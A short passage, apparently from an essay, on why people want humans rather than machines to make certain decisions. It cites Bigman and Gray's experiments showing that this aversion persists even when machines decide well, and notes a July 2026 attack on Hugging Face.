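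These answers suggest that many people want humans to make certain decisions, but their reasons may differ. One person may think it wrong for a machine to give religious advice, and another may expect the advice to be bad. Pollsters could tell them apart by asking whether they would still object if the machine advised as well as the best human. Bigman and Gray's experiments came close to this and found that people's aversion persisted even when the machine decided well. All of this evidence predates the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have made more people fear the consequences of AI without changing how many object to it in principle.
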